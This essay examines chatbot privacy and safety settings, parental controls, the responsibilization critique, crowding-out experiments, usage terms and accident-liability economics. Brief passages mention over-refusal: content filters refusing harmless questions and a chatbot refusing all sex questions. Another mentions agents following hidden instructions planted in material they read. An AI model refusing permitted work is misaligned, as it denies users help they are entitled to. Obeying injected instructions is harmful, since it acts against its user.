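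Anthropic presented the update as giving users a choice, which was partly true. It announced the change within the product instead of only revising a policy that few people read, and it explained what it wanted the data for, including better detection of scams and abuse. Users could refuse in a few seconds. But because the switch was preset to allow training, users who clicked through in a hurry gave the same answer as those who were willing. Anthropic could have measured the preset's effect by showing a random half of its users the same pop-up with the switch off. If the share allowing training had barely changed, the preset would have been harmless, but if it had collapsed, most of the consent would have come from the preset.

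A user can turn training off at any time, but ICAI notes that Anthropic can't withdraw data it has already used. A person who misreads the pop-up and notices months later can therefore protect only their future data.

### What users know and what they do

In the largest of the recent studies of users, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and questioned 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. More than half (54%) did not know that a company could use their data to improve a model, and another 10% believed it didn't. 76% were unsure whether they could opt out. Like the parents who had never heard of parental controls, most of these people couldn't have made a considered decision about opting out. The survey is now more than two years old, and awareness may have grown since.

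Among people who used chatbots at work, 22% said they always edited out sensitive details, and 29% said they never used a chatbot with sensitive information. People tend to overstate how cautious they are, so it helps to observe their behavior.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports a study of ten computer science students at an American university. The students did ordinary tasks, such as searching a housing contract and drafting emails, in a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers, and the researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. Eight of the ten showed no sign of considering privacy. One left out some details at first but later included them, and one barely used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings,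 which were in the same place as in ChatGPT.

A few days later the students did similar tasks with a panel added. When a student tried to send a message containing certain kinds of personal detail, the panel held it back, highlighted the details and offered to remove, replace or generalise them. It also had shortcuts to ChatGPT's own controls for training and memory. This time eight of the ten noticed those controls and five used at least one. Eight used the panel to disguise at least some details.

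The training switch was the same in both sessions. The difference was that the panel showed it to the students when they were about to disclose something. The wording of its description also mattered. One student said she would opt out of training, but left it on after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's own.

The sample of ten people is tiny. Even if they had been chosen at random, a result of eight would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and these were volunteers from one department. They all used the plain version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. They were also handling made-up data, so they had less reason to be careful. On the other hand, computer science students should be better than most people at finding a settings menu. The same team's *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools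 into Conversational Agents* (2026) is also based on ten students and a near-identical set-up, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

The panel may also have given some students false reassurance, as parental controls can give parents. Four students noticed or suspected that it had missed sensitive details, such as a bank account number, but did nothing about them. Another stopped disguising details after he turned off training and memory, because he trusted the company to keep its promise.

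Some users are aware of the privacy risks. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, collected about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and used a classifier to find some 30,000 on security or privacy. Some of the writers adjusted their settings, some thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and others had given up because they saw the loss of their data as unavoidable. A company cannot tell these resigned users from contented ones by looking at its figures. The researchers read only 440 of the posts closely, and people who post about privacy are unusual, so the study is better evidence that these attitudes exist than of how common they are.

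### Permission prompts in AI agents

Prompts work well at the right moment, but using more of them can cause problems. For example, an AI agent, which carries out tasks such as running programs or sending email, may ask its user for permission before each risky step. A long task can involve dozens of these requests.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using its programming agent, Claude Code, approve about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic describes the problem as approval fatigue, but the approval rate alone can't show that users have stopped reading. If only one request in 100 is a mistake, someone who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will approve 99% of them. A better test would include some requests that any attentive user should refuse and count how many of them users approve.

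People still have a good reason to stop reading prompts. Someone who spends ten seconds on each of 200 prompts a day loses 33 minutes and may catch one bad request or none. After a week of harmless prompts, tapping "yes" becomes a habit, and people approve a dangerous request just as quickly. Apple's prompt avoided this by appearing once per app. The students saw their panel over about an hour, so the study can't show whether they would still have read it after a month.

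These approvals matter more as people connect chatbots to other software. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 24% of those who used chatbots at work had given one access to another program, such as their calendar or email. Half of that group also gave it material they had not written. Such material can contain hidden instructions that a vulnerable agent will follow, and the last safeguard may then be a tired user's decision to approve or refuse the action.

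A developer can reduce the number of questions users have to answer by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic did this in 2025 by running Claude Code inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network, and said this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The limits also hold when nobody is paying attention. Prompts remain useful for the few decisions that depend on what the user wants, such as whether to send a particular email.

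### Where the comparison with safety breaks down

Experience with privacy settings suggests that low use of a hard-to-find control is weak evidence about whether people want what it does. That lesson applies fairly directly to safety settings. Other lessons apply less well, because a privacy choice mostly concerns the chooser's own data.

Even that is only roughly true, because contracts, emails and customer complaints are full of other people's details, and those people get no prompt. One student in the panel study admitted she was more careful with her own contact details than with someone else's, "which is not good." King and colleagues add that models can infer information about people who have never used a chatbot.

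Safety settings often protect someone other than the person who chooses them. An adult who shares his medical history with a chatbot can at least claim to have accepted the risk for himself. A father who never opened a settings page has not accepted any risk on his daughter's behalf in that sense, and if a chatbot helps one user harass another, the victim had no setting to choose. Consent is a weak justification even when the person consenting bears the risk, and it is weaker when someone else does.

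The strength of the paternalism objection also depends on the user's age. It is strongest when a rule overrides a competent adult's decision about his own affairs. Parents and the law already make many decisions for a thirteen-year-old, so a protective default takes less away from her. Parent-locked defaults, such as those in Meta's settlement with American states, also leave the family a way to disagree. The objection regains much of its strength for a seventeen-year-old with a serious question about sex or drugs.

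Protective defaults can inconvenience users more when they govern safety than when they govern privacy. Claude answers the same way whether or not a user has refused training on their data, so refusing takes away nothing the user would notice. A content filter changes the answers and can refuse a harmless question. Some protective privacy settings also make a chatbot less useful. Seven of the ten students preferred to keep the chatbot's memory on because it made their work easier.

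Privacy and safety can also conflict. A parent alert on ChatGPT requires software to scan a teenager's conversations and a stranger to read some of them. Wheeler points out that even after a user opts out of training, Anthropic may still process chats it has flagged for safety review. If the opt-out also covered those chats, a person planning to hurt someone could switch off the review by changing a privacy setting.

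## What is the responsibilization critique, and how well does it hold?

Critics of both privacy settings and parental controls say that a company builds something risky, gives people a tool for managing the risk, and then blames any harm on their failure to use it. Scholars call this responsibilization, which means making individuals responsible for a risk that an institution used to handle or could handle.

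### From burglar alarms to age checks

The idea comes from criminology. In *The Limits of the Sovereign State* (1996), David Garland described governments that had come to accept high crime as normal and doubted that the police could reduce it alone. These governments pressed others to help, such as shopkeepers, manufacturers, town planners, employers and parents. Garland called this a "responsibilization strategy". In his view, the state kept its police and prisons and took on the new job of organising everyone else, so it was not simply shedding work.

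The sociologist Nikolas Rose, often writing with Peter Miller, described a broader way of governing through people's own choices. A government offers advice, targets and expert standards instead of giving orders, and people who are free to choose come under pressure to choose well. The criminologist Pat O'Malley used the term "prudentialism" for a result of this, in which societies that had shared risks through public insurance began to expect people to buy their own insurance, stay healthy and fit good locks. People then see a burglary victim without an alarm as careless as well as unlucky.

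Garland, Rose and O'Malley were mostly describing how governments worked. Later writers used the idea more as a criticism, especially where people could not do what governments asked. Karen Renaud, who studies cybersecurity, makes this criticism of official advice on staying safe online. Governments publish guidance, assume people will follow it, and expect them to accept the consequences if something goes wrong. Renaud and her colleagues think this is not enough, because securing a device takes specialist skill. Governments also expect parents to teach their children about online safety, though many parents' own knowledge is out of date.

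Jarvie and Renaud (2024), in *Online Age Verification*, apply the same criticism to companies. Governments tell websites to keep children out of adult spaces but leave the companies to work out how. The British privacy regulator's list of possible methods even includes asking users to state their own age. Jarvie and Renaud want governments to say what error rates are acceptable, how to protect children's privacy and which suppliers to trust. Without that help, they argue, companies install age checks that either invade privacy or don't work.

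This stretches the idea a long way. A small web forum may have as little idea what to do as a parent, but Meta can hire engineers, test a dozen methods and change its own product. Governments often set a goal and let companies choose the means. The objection to shifting a duty therefore has force when the party that receives it can't carry it out, not merely because the duty has moved.

### The critique as an argument

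Applied to safety settings, the critique has five premises:

1. The risk arises from how a company designed its product.
2. The company gives users or parents a tool for managing the risk.
3. The tool is too weak to control the risk, or takes too much time or skill to use.
4. When harm follows, people blame the user or parent.
5. The company comes under less pressure to change the design.

If all five hold, people may end up less safe than if the company had never offered the tool, because the tool has taken the place of a better design.

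Anyone can check the second premise by opening a settings menu. The first premise combines a factual claim with a moral judgement. A chatbot company trained the model that replies to a depressed teenager, although it didn't cause her depression. To test the factual claim, the company could change the model for a random half of its users and compare outcomes between the two halves. The experiment couldn't settle how much of the remaining harm the company should answer for, which is a moral question.

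Adoption rates and product tests are evidence about the third premise. It looks true of Snapchat's linked accounts, which fewer than 1% of teenagers had, and much less true of the overnight curfew, which most of the British families managed to keep. *Digital Safety Debates and Regulatory Environments*, a study of the parliamentary debates over Britain's online safety law, gives an example from outside parenting. If neither the state nor companies blocked scam adverts, consumers would become the "last line of defence", even though witnesses had given Parliament plenty of evidence that ordinary people could not spot the scams.

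The fourth premise is about both what people do and whether they are right to do it. People do sometimes blame parents. Howell, for example, cites surveys in which only about half of parents use the available controls, and concludes that parents, not legislators or platforms, are ultimately responsible for children's safety.

*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) also provides some experimental evidence, from two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely than those who read about taxes and mandates to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to give money to a group that educates individuals instead of one that seeks wider reform. But the first result may partly reflect a shift towards blaming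 organisations among those who read about taxes and mandates.

A more direct test would describe the same chatbot harm to two groups and tell only one of them that the parents had left a control off. If that group blamed the company less, the fourth premise would hold for chatbots.

They would not necessarily be right to blame the company less. Responsibility doesn't have to be a fixed amount divided between parties, though people tend to treat it that way. If two drivers both run a red light and collide, each can be fully to blame. Similarly, a parent's carelessness can help explain a harm without excusing a company that could have prevented it.

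Without the fifth premise, the critique is a complaint about unfair blame. That complaint is serious, but it gives no reason to think that anyone would be safer if the company withdrew the tool. The fifth premise doesn't depend on the fourth, since people may put less pressure on a company because they think the problem is solved, even if they blame nobody.

### Do small measures weaken support for large ones?

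The best-known case for the fifth premise is Chater and Loewenstein's *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023; first published online in 2022). The two behavioural scientists spent years designing small measures to improve people's choices and now think this was a mistake. They distinguish two kinds of policy. An i-frame policy tries to change what individuals do within the existing system, for example by showing households how much electricity their neighbours use. An s-frame policy changes the system itself, for example with a tax or a ban. They worry that i-frame policies achieve little and also "crowd out" s-frame policies by drawing support away from them.

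On the first worry, they cite an analysis of 126 trials of nudges by two large American teams, covering 23 million people. (A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose.) The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote the book *Nudge* and has worked in the US government, points out in *Behavioral Science in the Administrative State* (2023) that the analysis left out defaults, which are usually the most powerful nudges. His objection fits the record on safety and privacy settings, where defaults reach far more people than menus do.

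For years there was little direct evidence for crowding out. In 2017 the economist Richard Thaler, Sunstein's co-author, complained in a blog post that the only reference anyone had given for the effect was an opinion article by Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this lack of evidence led them to design an experiment.

Six experiments published in 2019 had about 4,400 participants in all. In the first, some people chose between a carbon tax and doing nothing. Others could also choose a green-energy default, which would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. This second group could pick either policy, both or neither. Some of the later experiments instead asked everyone about both policies but varied the order.

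| Participants | Support for the tax, alone or asked about first | Support with the default available or asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Larger repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Same repeat, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| New group, costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| Same experiment, but with an unrelated default for pensions | 44% | 44% |
| New group, order changed | 61% | 43% |
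| Graduates of a public policy school, order changed | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment, order changed | 70% | 60% |

Chance could plausibly explain each of three falls (72% to 63%, 46% to 38% and 70% to 60%), but together the results point clearly in one direction. The pension default made no difference to support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to approve two policies at once. More than half of the policy graduates had held jobs in which they influenced policy, so expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect.

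Some of the fall in support for the carbon tax may be sensible, since someone who dislikes the tax but prefers it to doing nothing should change their answer when a third option appears. But people also overrated the default. In the first experiment, they expected it to work about as well as the tax, when it would do far less. In the last experiment, before asking about the tax, the researchers told some people how little the default would achieve. Support for the tax was 72% in that group, compared with 60% among those who weren't told, and the default stayed about as popular as before.

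Other experiments have looked at what happens after people act themselves. In a Japanese study by Werfel (2017), people who had to report their energy-saving habits became less willing to support a carbon tax. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, even a reminder about recycling made those who thought recycling was important 15% less likely to support the tax.

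Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, used a similar task in the United States and found a smaller effect that depended on the wording. In their first experiment, some of the 3,182 participants ticked off things they did to save energy, and then everyone rated a carbon tax. Ticking the list lowered support when participants read that households would pay about $60 more a month, but made no clear difference when they read that industry would pay. In a second experiment with 1,599 people, support for the tax that households would pay was 50% without the list and 45% with it, a gap that chance could explain. Support was 57% among people who also wrote about how their habits reflected their values and identity.

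Pooling their two experiments, Sparkman and colleagues estimated that the list alone lowered support by about an eighth of a standard deviation, or roughly a quarter of a point on their seven-point scale. The pooled effect in the 2019 experiments was more than twice as large, but those experiments tested a rival policy rather than a reminder of past effort. Reminders can also have opposing effects. In surveys by Karine Lacroix and colleagues, summarised in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does Personal Climate Change Mitigation Behavior Influence Collective Behavior*, people reminded of their green habits felt more strongly that they had done enough, but also thought of themselves as more environmentally minded.

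None of these experiments is about online safety. A carbon tax costs the person answering the survey money, while a duty to make a chatbot safer falls on the company that runs it. If the American result about who pays also applies to online safety, a mother who has set quiet hours may be no less willing to support a duty on OpenAI. The 2019 experiments also look at whether a default, as a mild policy, displaces a strong one. They don't directly test whether an opt-in tool displaces a safer design.

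Sunstein rejects the idea of crowding out. He says he worked on well over 2,000 US regulations and knows of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals stopped or delayed a larger reform. He thinks surveys are weak evidence of how laws and regulations get made. He finds the opposite effect more plausible, because a small measure can alert people to a problem. Countries that put warnings on cigarette packets also taxed cigarettes and banned smoking in many public places.

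Sunstein's experience is worth taking seriously, but a regulator mostly sees the proposals that reach a government office. If a company's promise of better controls persuades legislators not to propose a law, that office will have no record of it. Sunstein was also mainly defending behavioural scientists and regulators, who usually want the reforms, whereas a company that offers a control may want to avoid them. Chater and Loewenstein give many examples of businesses that promoted individual responsibility while lobbying against regulation. *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals* begins with a famous television advert of an actor in Native American costume paddling a canoe through floating rubbish. The advert told viewers that people start pollution and people can stop it, and the anti-littering group behind it had the support of drinks and packaging companies. Sunstein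 replies that such campaigns are hardly the reason a country lacks a particular law. He may be right, but they could still have made a law somewhat less likely.

The record with AI and social media is mixed. OpenAI began making its main filter automatic within four months of launching parental controls, so the controls didn't end the pressure to do more. Juries returned two verdicts against Meta in March 2026, described in *Regulate companies, not children* (2026) from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), even though Meta had offered parental supervision tools for years. But nobody knows whether either company would have changed its products sooner without parental controls to point to.

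Even if crowding out is real, a control can still be worth having. It does more good than harm as long as

harm the control prevents > fall in the chance of a better design × harm the better design would prevent

In the earlier illustration, an opt-in parent alert prevented harm in 24 of 1,000 serious episodes when 10% of teenagers had linked accounts. If a better model would prevent harm in 300 of them (an invented number), the alert is worth having unless it lowers the chance of getting that model by more than 8 percentage points. At Snapchat's linking rate of 0.7%, the alert would prevent harm in fewer than two episodes, and a drop of about 0.6 points in that chance would cancel the benefit. Crowding out is therefore most worrying for controls that hardly anyone uses.

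The experiments can't show how large the drop would be. A 15-point fall in survey support might not change a law's chances of passing, or it might defeat the law in a close vote.

### Putting responsibility into the terms

A company can also make users responsible through the terms they accept, without giving them any settings. A developer's acceptable use policy sets rules for what users may do with its AI system. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions, on uses ranging from spam to surveillance. He argues that these policies shift responsibility and legal liability from developers to users.

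His best example is self-harm. A rule against generating self-harm content makes sense for someone who wants to spread it online. It makes very little sense for a teenager who wants to hurt herself and turns to a chatbot for help, because she has technically broken a rule that ought to protect her.

A long list of banned uses is weak evidence of safety. Developers that let anyone download their models banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for those that kept their models on their own servers. Yet once someone is running a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer usually can't see what they do with it. Klyman suggests that bans may cost these developers less because they can't enforce them. Only four of the 30 policies explicitly banned content that promotes eating disorders. (The comparison dates from April 2024, so some policies will have changed.)

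Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which govern what users do, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model does. The two can work together, so that a rule for users also helps to shape the product. OpenAI, for example, said it had removed some content that broke its usage policies from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. Acceptable use policies also influence businesses, whose lawyers read them. Such a policy shifts responsibility to users mainly when the developer writes it and does nothing else.

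Some terms go further and make users pay. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires users to cover Meta against claims by other people that arise from their use or distribution of the models. If a small company builds a homework helper on Llama and a pupil's family sues Meta, Meta could ask the company to bear the cost. This is reasonable if the company stripped out the safeguards, but much less so if the harm came from a flaw in Llama that the company had no way of finding.

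The terms for programming tools follow a similar pattern. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 documents from nine providers of AI coding assistants. The providers generally let users own the assistant's output and make them responsible for whether it is correct, safe and legal. GitHub's terms make users fully responsible for its assistant's suggestions. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater.

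OpenAI protects some business customers against certain claims over what its models produce, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. This makes the critique's fourth premise a contract term, since a customer who leaves a safety tool unused loses the protection. A reasonable argument for the term is that it gives customers a reason to use the tools, just as people have a reason to lock their doors if their insurer may refuse to pay for a burglary when the door was unlocked. But, as with a parent who never linked an account, leaving a tool unused does not by itself make the customer responsible.

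Holding programmers responsible for the code they accept is sensible when they read it line by line. Treude points out that this becomes harder to justify as AI agents carry out long tasks with less supervision. The terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, so a programmer who has approved a hundred permission prompts may be answerable for a change she never really looked at. Users also mostly see the terms when they open an account, and the tools rarely remind them of these obligations as they work.

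These claims are about what the documents say. Disclaimers were common in software long before chatbots. A court may refuse to enforce them, though companies do cite their terms of use as a defence.

### Replies to the critique

Howell bases her case for parental responsibility partly on low use of the controls and partly on a comparison with television. A rule that keeps violent films off the air until late at night can't stop a determined ten-year-old from watching one, but a parent in the house can. On this view, parents were always responsible, so nobody has shifted responsibility onto them. Howell also objects that a law making companies decide what children may see takes away parents' authority. A father may want his daughter to read frank accounts of war, drugs or sex, but a cautious company may not let her.

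That reply works well for questions about bedtime or what a particular child is ready to read, but less well for how a chatbot answers. Parents can find out what is in a broadcast film beforehand because everyone sees the same one, but they can't check a chatbot's answers first because it writes a new one for each child. Having authority over a child also doesn't make a parent liable for other people's products. A food company is still responsible for contaminated food, even though parents decide what their children eat.

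Families differ too, as companies often point out, and settings can allow for this. Nintendo's parental controls, for example, have separate levels for young children, older children and teenagers, and parents can adjust these as a child grows up.

Children's own interests can conflict with parental control. In *The Youth Online Safety Movement Needs to Respect Children’s Autonomy*, Ortiz De Leon (2025) argues that many controls treat young people as something to contain, and that intrusive monitoring often backfires. She would let teenagers see the same dashboard as their parents, appeal restrictions, and regain access to most features at 16. She also proposes a hidden list of trusted topics, so that a gay teenager in a hostile home could find supportive material without alerting their parents. Howell would presumably object to that list. Parental authority and children's autonomy are both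 reasons to be wary of company rules, but they support quite different settings.

Autonomy is also a reason to object to some developer duties. IHRB wants governments to regulate companies, yet it warns against shutting children out of the internet, because for some of them it is the only place to learn about sexuality or get help. A chatbot that refuses every question about sex leaves these teenagers without that help, just as a hostile parent would. Teaching young people to look after themselves can also help. Ortiz De Leon reports that children were more likely to review their privacy settings after playing a game about online manners that the British regulator Ofcom piloted. This makes children responsible for part of their own safety, which seems like a good thing.

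Another reply is that controls and duties can complement each other. Even Chater and Loewenstein accept that governments have fought smoking with both gruesome labels and taxes. Controls can also increase the pressure on a company, because each one is a promise that outsiders can test. Fairplay's report on Instagram's teen safety tools embarrassed Meta because the company had advertised those tools to parents. OpenAI used a help page to explain the delay in its parent alerts, but only after testers found that alerts weren't arriving.

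Giving companies more control has drawbacks too. Klyman notes that developers often have to watch users' conversations closely to enforce their rules, and a leak could expose those conversations. Strict enforcement can also hinder people who look for dangerous flaws. He cites research finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their usage rules. The scope of a duty to block harmful content also depends on who defines harm. Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies, using language from Chinese regulations, forbid users to generate content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state.

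This is a serious objection to any broad duty to prevent "harmful" answers, but it has less force against narrower duties. A company can train a model not to give instructions for suicide without recording who asked, but parent alerts require scanning teenagers' conversations. Some user-side controls therefore involve more surveillance than some developer duties.

### Telling sharing from shifting

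One useful sign is whether any protection remains when the user does nothing. Sunstein cites a 1983 case in which the US Supreme Court compared two kinds of seat belt. People have to buckle a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic one keeps working until somebody detaches it. ChatGPT's content filter for teenagers is like the automatic belt, as long as OpenAI has recognised the user as a teenager. A parent has to set up quiet hours, but they then work every night, so they don't closely match either belt.

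Some controls, such as parent alerts, fail this test because they can't work without the family. A better question for these is whether the company still does the part of the job that only it can do. Asking the parent to help is sharing the work if the company detects the crisis well and the model also responds well on its own, but the company is shifting its own work to the parent if the model responds badly and the company treats the alert as the remedy.

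It also matters who gains when people leave a control unused. Meta had a commercial reason to keep Take a Break off by default, but a company gains nothing obvious when a parent fails to choose a bedtime. A commercial gain makes the company's choice of default harder to trust, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

The last sign is whether the company publishes how many people use a control and what happens when they do.

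| Protection | If the user does nothing | Figures the company has published |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's filter for teenagers | It is on, if OpenAI recognises the user's age | No error rates that outsiders could check |
| ChatGPT's parent alerts | No alert | No adoption rate or rate of missed cases |
| Instagram's Take a Break, before it became a default | No reminder | The share of adopters who kept it on, but not how many adopted it |

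Publishing the figures would let outsiders see whether a control works. It might also reduce crowding out, just as telling people how little the green-energy default would do restored support for the carbon tax. A legislator who hears that a chatbot has parental controls may reasonably think most families are covered, but she is less likely to think so if she also hears that fewer than one teenager in a hundred has a linked account.

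## Who is best placed to prevent a given harm?

It is unfair to leave a safety job to people who can't do it well, so it helps to know who can do which job. Whatever the law in a particular country says, economists who study accidents can work this out by comparing how much money, time and inconvenience it would take each party to make a harm less likely.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) note that it can be the injurer, the victim or a third party. With chatbots, the third party might be Apple or Google, which could check a child's age once for every app on a phone.

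In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) describes an accident that would cost 100, which the injurer could prevent by spending 10 or the victim by spending 20. The injurer should spend the 10, and anything the victim also spends is wasted.

If bargaining cost nothing, it would hardly matter who first had the burden of preventing a harm. A victim who bore the loss would pay the injurer to take a precaution whenever it cost the injurer less than it saved the victim. But millions of parents can't negotiate with OpenAI, so whoever starts with the burden usually keeps it.

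If nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, would put the cost on the party that can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act. This tends to favour putting the cost on a chatbot company. If parents are better placed to prevent the harm, the company can reach all of them with one message, while parents who want a better model have no comparable way to reach the company. Calabresi and Melamed also accept that a society may care about fairness and the distribution of wealth as well as total cost. For example, an hour spent setting up parental controls is a bigger sacrifice for a single mother with two jobs than for a parent with free evenings.

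The economist Mario Rizzo doubts that courts can apply the test at all because, as *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises his view, technology changes too fast and nobody has an objective measure of social cost. ChatGPT's content filter is a good example of such change, since the cheapest avoider shifted from the parent to OpenAI once the company began to predict ages. Still, even if the test is unclear in close cases, it can give a clear answer when one party's costs are many times the other's.

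### When both sides should take care

Often neither party can remove a risk alone. Shavell's model lets both of them reduce it:

total cost = x + y + p(x, y) × h

Here x is what the injurer spends on care, y is what the victim spends, p(x, y) is the probability of an accident given both, and h is the harm if it happens. The aim is the lowest total, which is usually not the lowest possible risk. Shavell illustrates this with an accident that would cost 100:

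| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Victim only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Injurer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

Both should take care here, even though the injurer's care alone reduces expected harm more than the victim's alone. The victim's care cuts expected harm by 4 (from 10 to 6) when the injurer is also careful, but only by 3 when the injurer does nothing. Economists call precautions complements when each is more effective alongside the other. The company's and the parent's roles in a parent alert, for example, are complements.

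Precautions are substitutes when one side's care makes the other's less useful. If a model reliably refuses to describe suicide methods, a parent gains little by checking the chats for such descriptions. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, point out that the simple form of Calabresi's test suits only the extreme case, in which one party's care leaves nothing useful for the other to do.

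The choice of liability rule changes what each side does. With Shavell's numbers, if both sides simply minimise their own costs, the results are:

| Rule | Injurer | Victim | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No care | Care | 14 |
| Strict liability: the injurer always pays | Care | No care | 13 |
| Negligence: the injurer pays only if careless | Care | Care | 11 |
| Strict liability, except that careless victims bear their own losses | Care | Care | 11 |

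Under negligence, the injurer spends 3 on precautions to avoid an expected liability of 12. The victim bears any remaining loss, and so spends 2 to reduce it from 10 to 6.

The second row is the economic version of a common worry, that parents will stop being careful if companies have to pay for everything. It assumes victims don't mind an accident if they are fully compensated. That may be true of a dented bicycle, but no payment makes a parent indifferent to a child's suicide attempt. Shavell says victims would still take care where money can't make up for the loss.

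Negligence also has weaknesses. An injurer who has taken enough care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so negligence gives it no reason to do less of the risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of careful drivers who still drive too many miles. Similarly, a chatbot company that met every standard for crisis replies would have no reason under negligence to limit the hours teenagers spent with its product. Courts also overlook kinds of care they can't easily observe, so companies have little reason under negligence to spend money on them.

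Customers could in theory push companies to make safer products without any legal liability, but only if they knew how risky each product was. Shavell describes diners who know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant can't charge more for better hygiene, so no restaurant spends more on it. Parents choosing a chatbot are in much the same position because companies don't publish how often their safeguards fail.

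Another problem is that parties who don't know each other's costs may each do too little to prevent harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety". One party's care also protects the other from liability, so the party taking care gets only part of the benefit. They show that fines for breaking a safety rule avoid the problem, because each party pays for its own lapse whether or not an accident follows, but their analysis assumes an ideal regulator. The problem seems less of a risk between OpenAI and a parent, since OpenAI knows its own costs and can guess the parent's. It is more of a risk among companies behind the same product, such as a model developer, the maker of an app built on the model, and the app store that distributes it.

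### One design change against five million set-ups

Suppose five million families have a teenager who uses a certain chatbot, and without protection the chatbot contributes to 1,000 serious incidents a year, each costing $500,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Parents can use a setting that prevents half the incidents in their own family. Finding, learning and updating it takes an hour a year, worth $20, and 10% of families do so. The developer could instead change the model, which would prevent 60% of incidents among the 90% of teenagers whose age the system recognises. This would cost $10 million in engineering, plus $30 million ($6 per teenager) for the nuisance of having harmless answers wrongly blocked.

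| Measure ($ million a year) | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Setting, 10% of families | 10 | 475 | 485 |
| Setting, every family | 100 | 250 | 350 |
| Design change | 40 | 230 | 270 |
| Design change, and setting in 10% of families | 50 | 218.5 | 268.5 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin. It spends about $74,000 for each incident it prevents, while families spend $200,000. The families' figure would be the same at any rate of uptake, because each extra family adds the same cost and the same average benefit. Low uptake is a separate problem, and it means that the setting leaves 950 of the 1,000 incidents in place. (Putting a price on a teenager's crisis is uncomfortable, but the comparison of $74,000 with $200,000 doesn't depend on it.)

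The two measures partly substitute for each other. Before the design change, the setting prevents $25 million of harm and takes $10 million of parents' time. Afterwards it prevents only $11.5 million of harm, barely more than the value of that time.

The result depends a good deal on the cost of wrongly blocked answers. If they cost each teenager $20 instead of $6, the design change would cost $110 million, or about $204,000 per incident, which would erase the developer's cost advantage. People who object to clumsy safety rules are in effect arguing that the cost of wrongly blocked answers is high, and for some filters they may be right.

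Unlike this table, a company's own budget would include the cost of the design change but not the parents' $10 million. Even a well-run company may therefore prefer the measure with the higher total cost, unless something makes it pay for the harm.

### When the family knows more

Some risks depend on facts that only the family has. Most fifteen-year-olds can safely ask how many calories are in a sandwich, but for a girl recovering from anorexia, an accurate answer may worsen the illness. The model can't detect her condition from the question alone.

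Suppose that 50,000 of the five million families have a child like this, and that such answers contribute to 200 relapses a year, each costing $100,000. The company could refuse all questions about diet, which would prevent half the relapses but annoy every teenager, at a cost of $10 each. Or it could spend $2 million on a setting that steers the model away from diet talk. In families that use it, the setting would also prevent half the relapses, and each family would spend the usual $20 of a parent's time. Perhaps 40% of the affected families would find it, since they have a strong reason to look.

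| Measure ($ million a year) | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Refuse diet questions from all teenagers | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Setting that families have to find | 2.4 | 16 | 18.4 |
| Setting that the company asks every family about | 3.6 | 12 | 15.6 |

The blanket rule is worse than doing nothing, and the parent is better placed to prevent the harm. In the last row, the company asks every family a question that takes half a minute, and 80% of the affected families turn the setting on. Even here, the parent supplies only one fact, and the developer has to make that fact easy to pass on and build a model that can use it.

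This example also depends on the parents knowing about the illness and being on the child's side. If they don't know about it, the family has no knowledge advantage, and the model must rely on what it can infer from the conversation.

### Design, then guard, then warn

Engineers have long had a rule of thumb for such choices. The international machinery standard ISO 12100 requires designers to remove a hazard if possible, then guard against any that remains, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. A paper shredder with a slot too narrow for fingers is safer than one with a wide slot and a lid, and both are safer than one with a wide slot and only a warning label.

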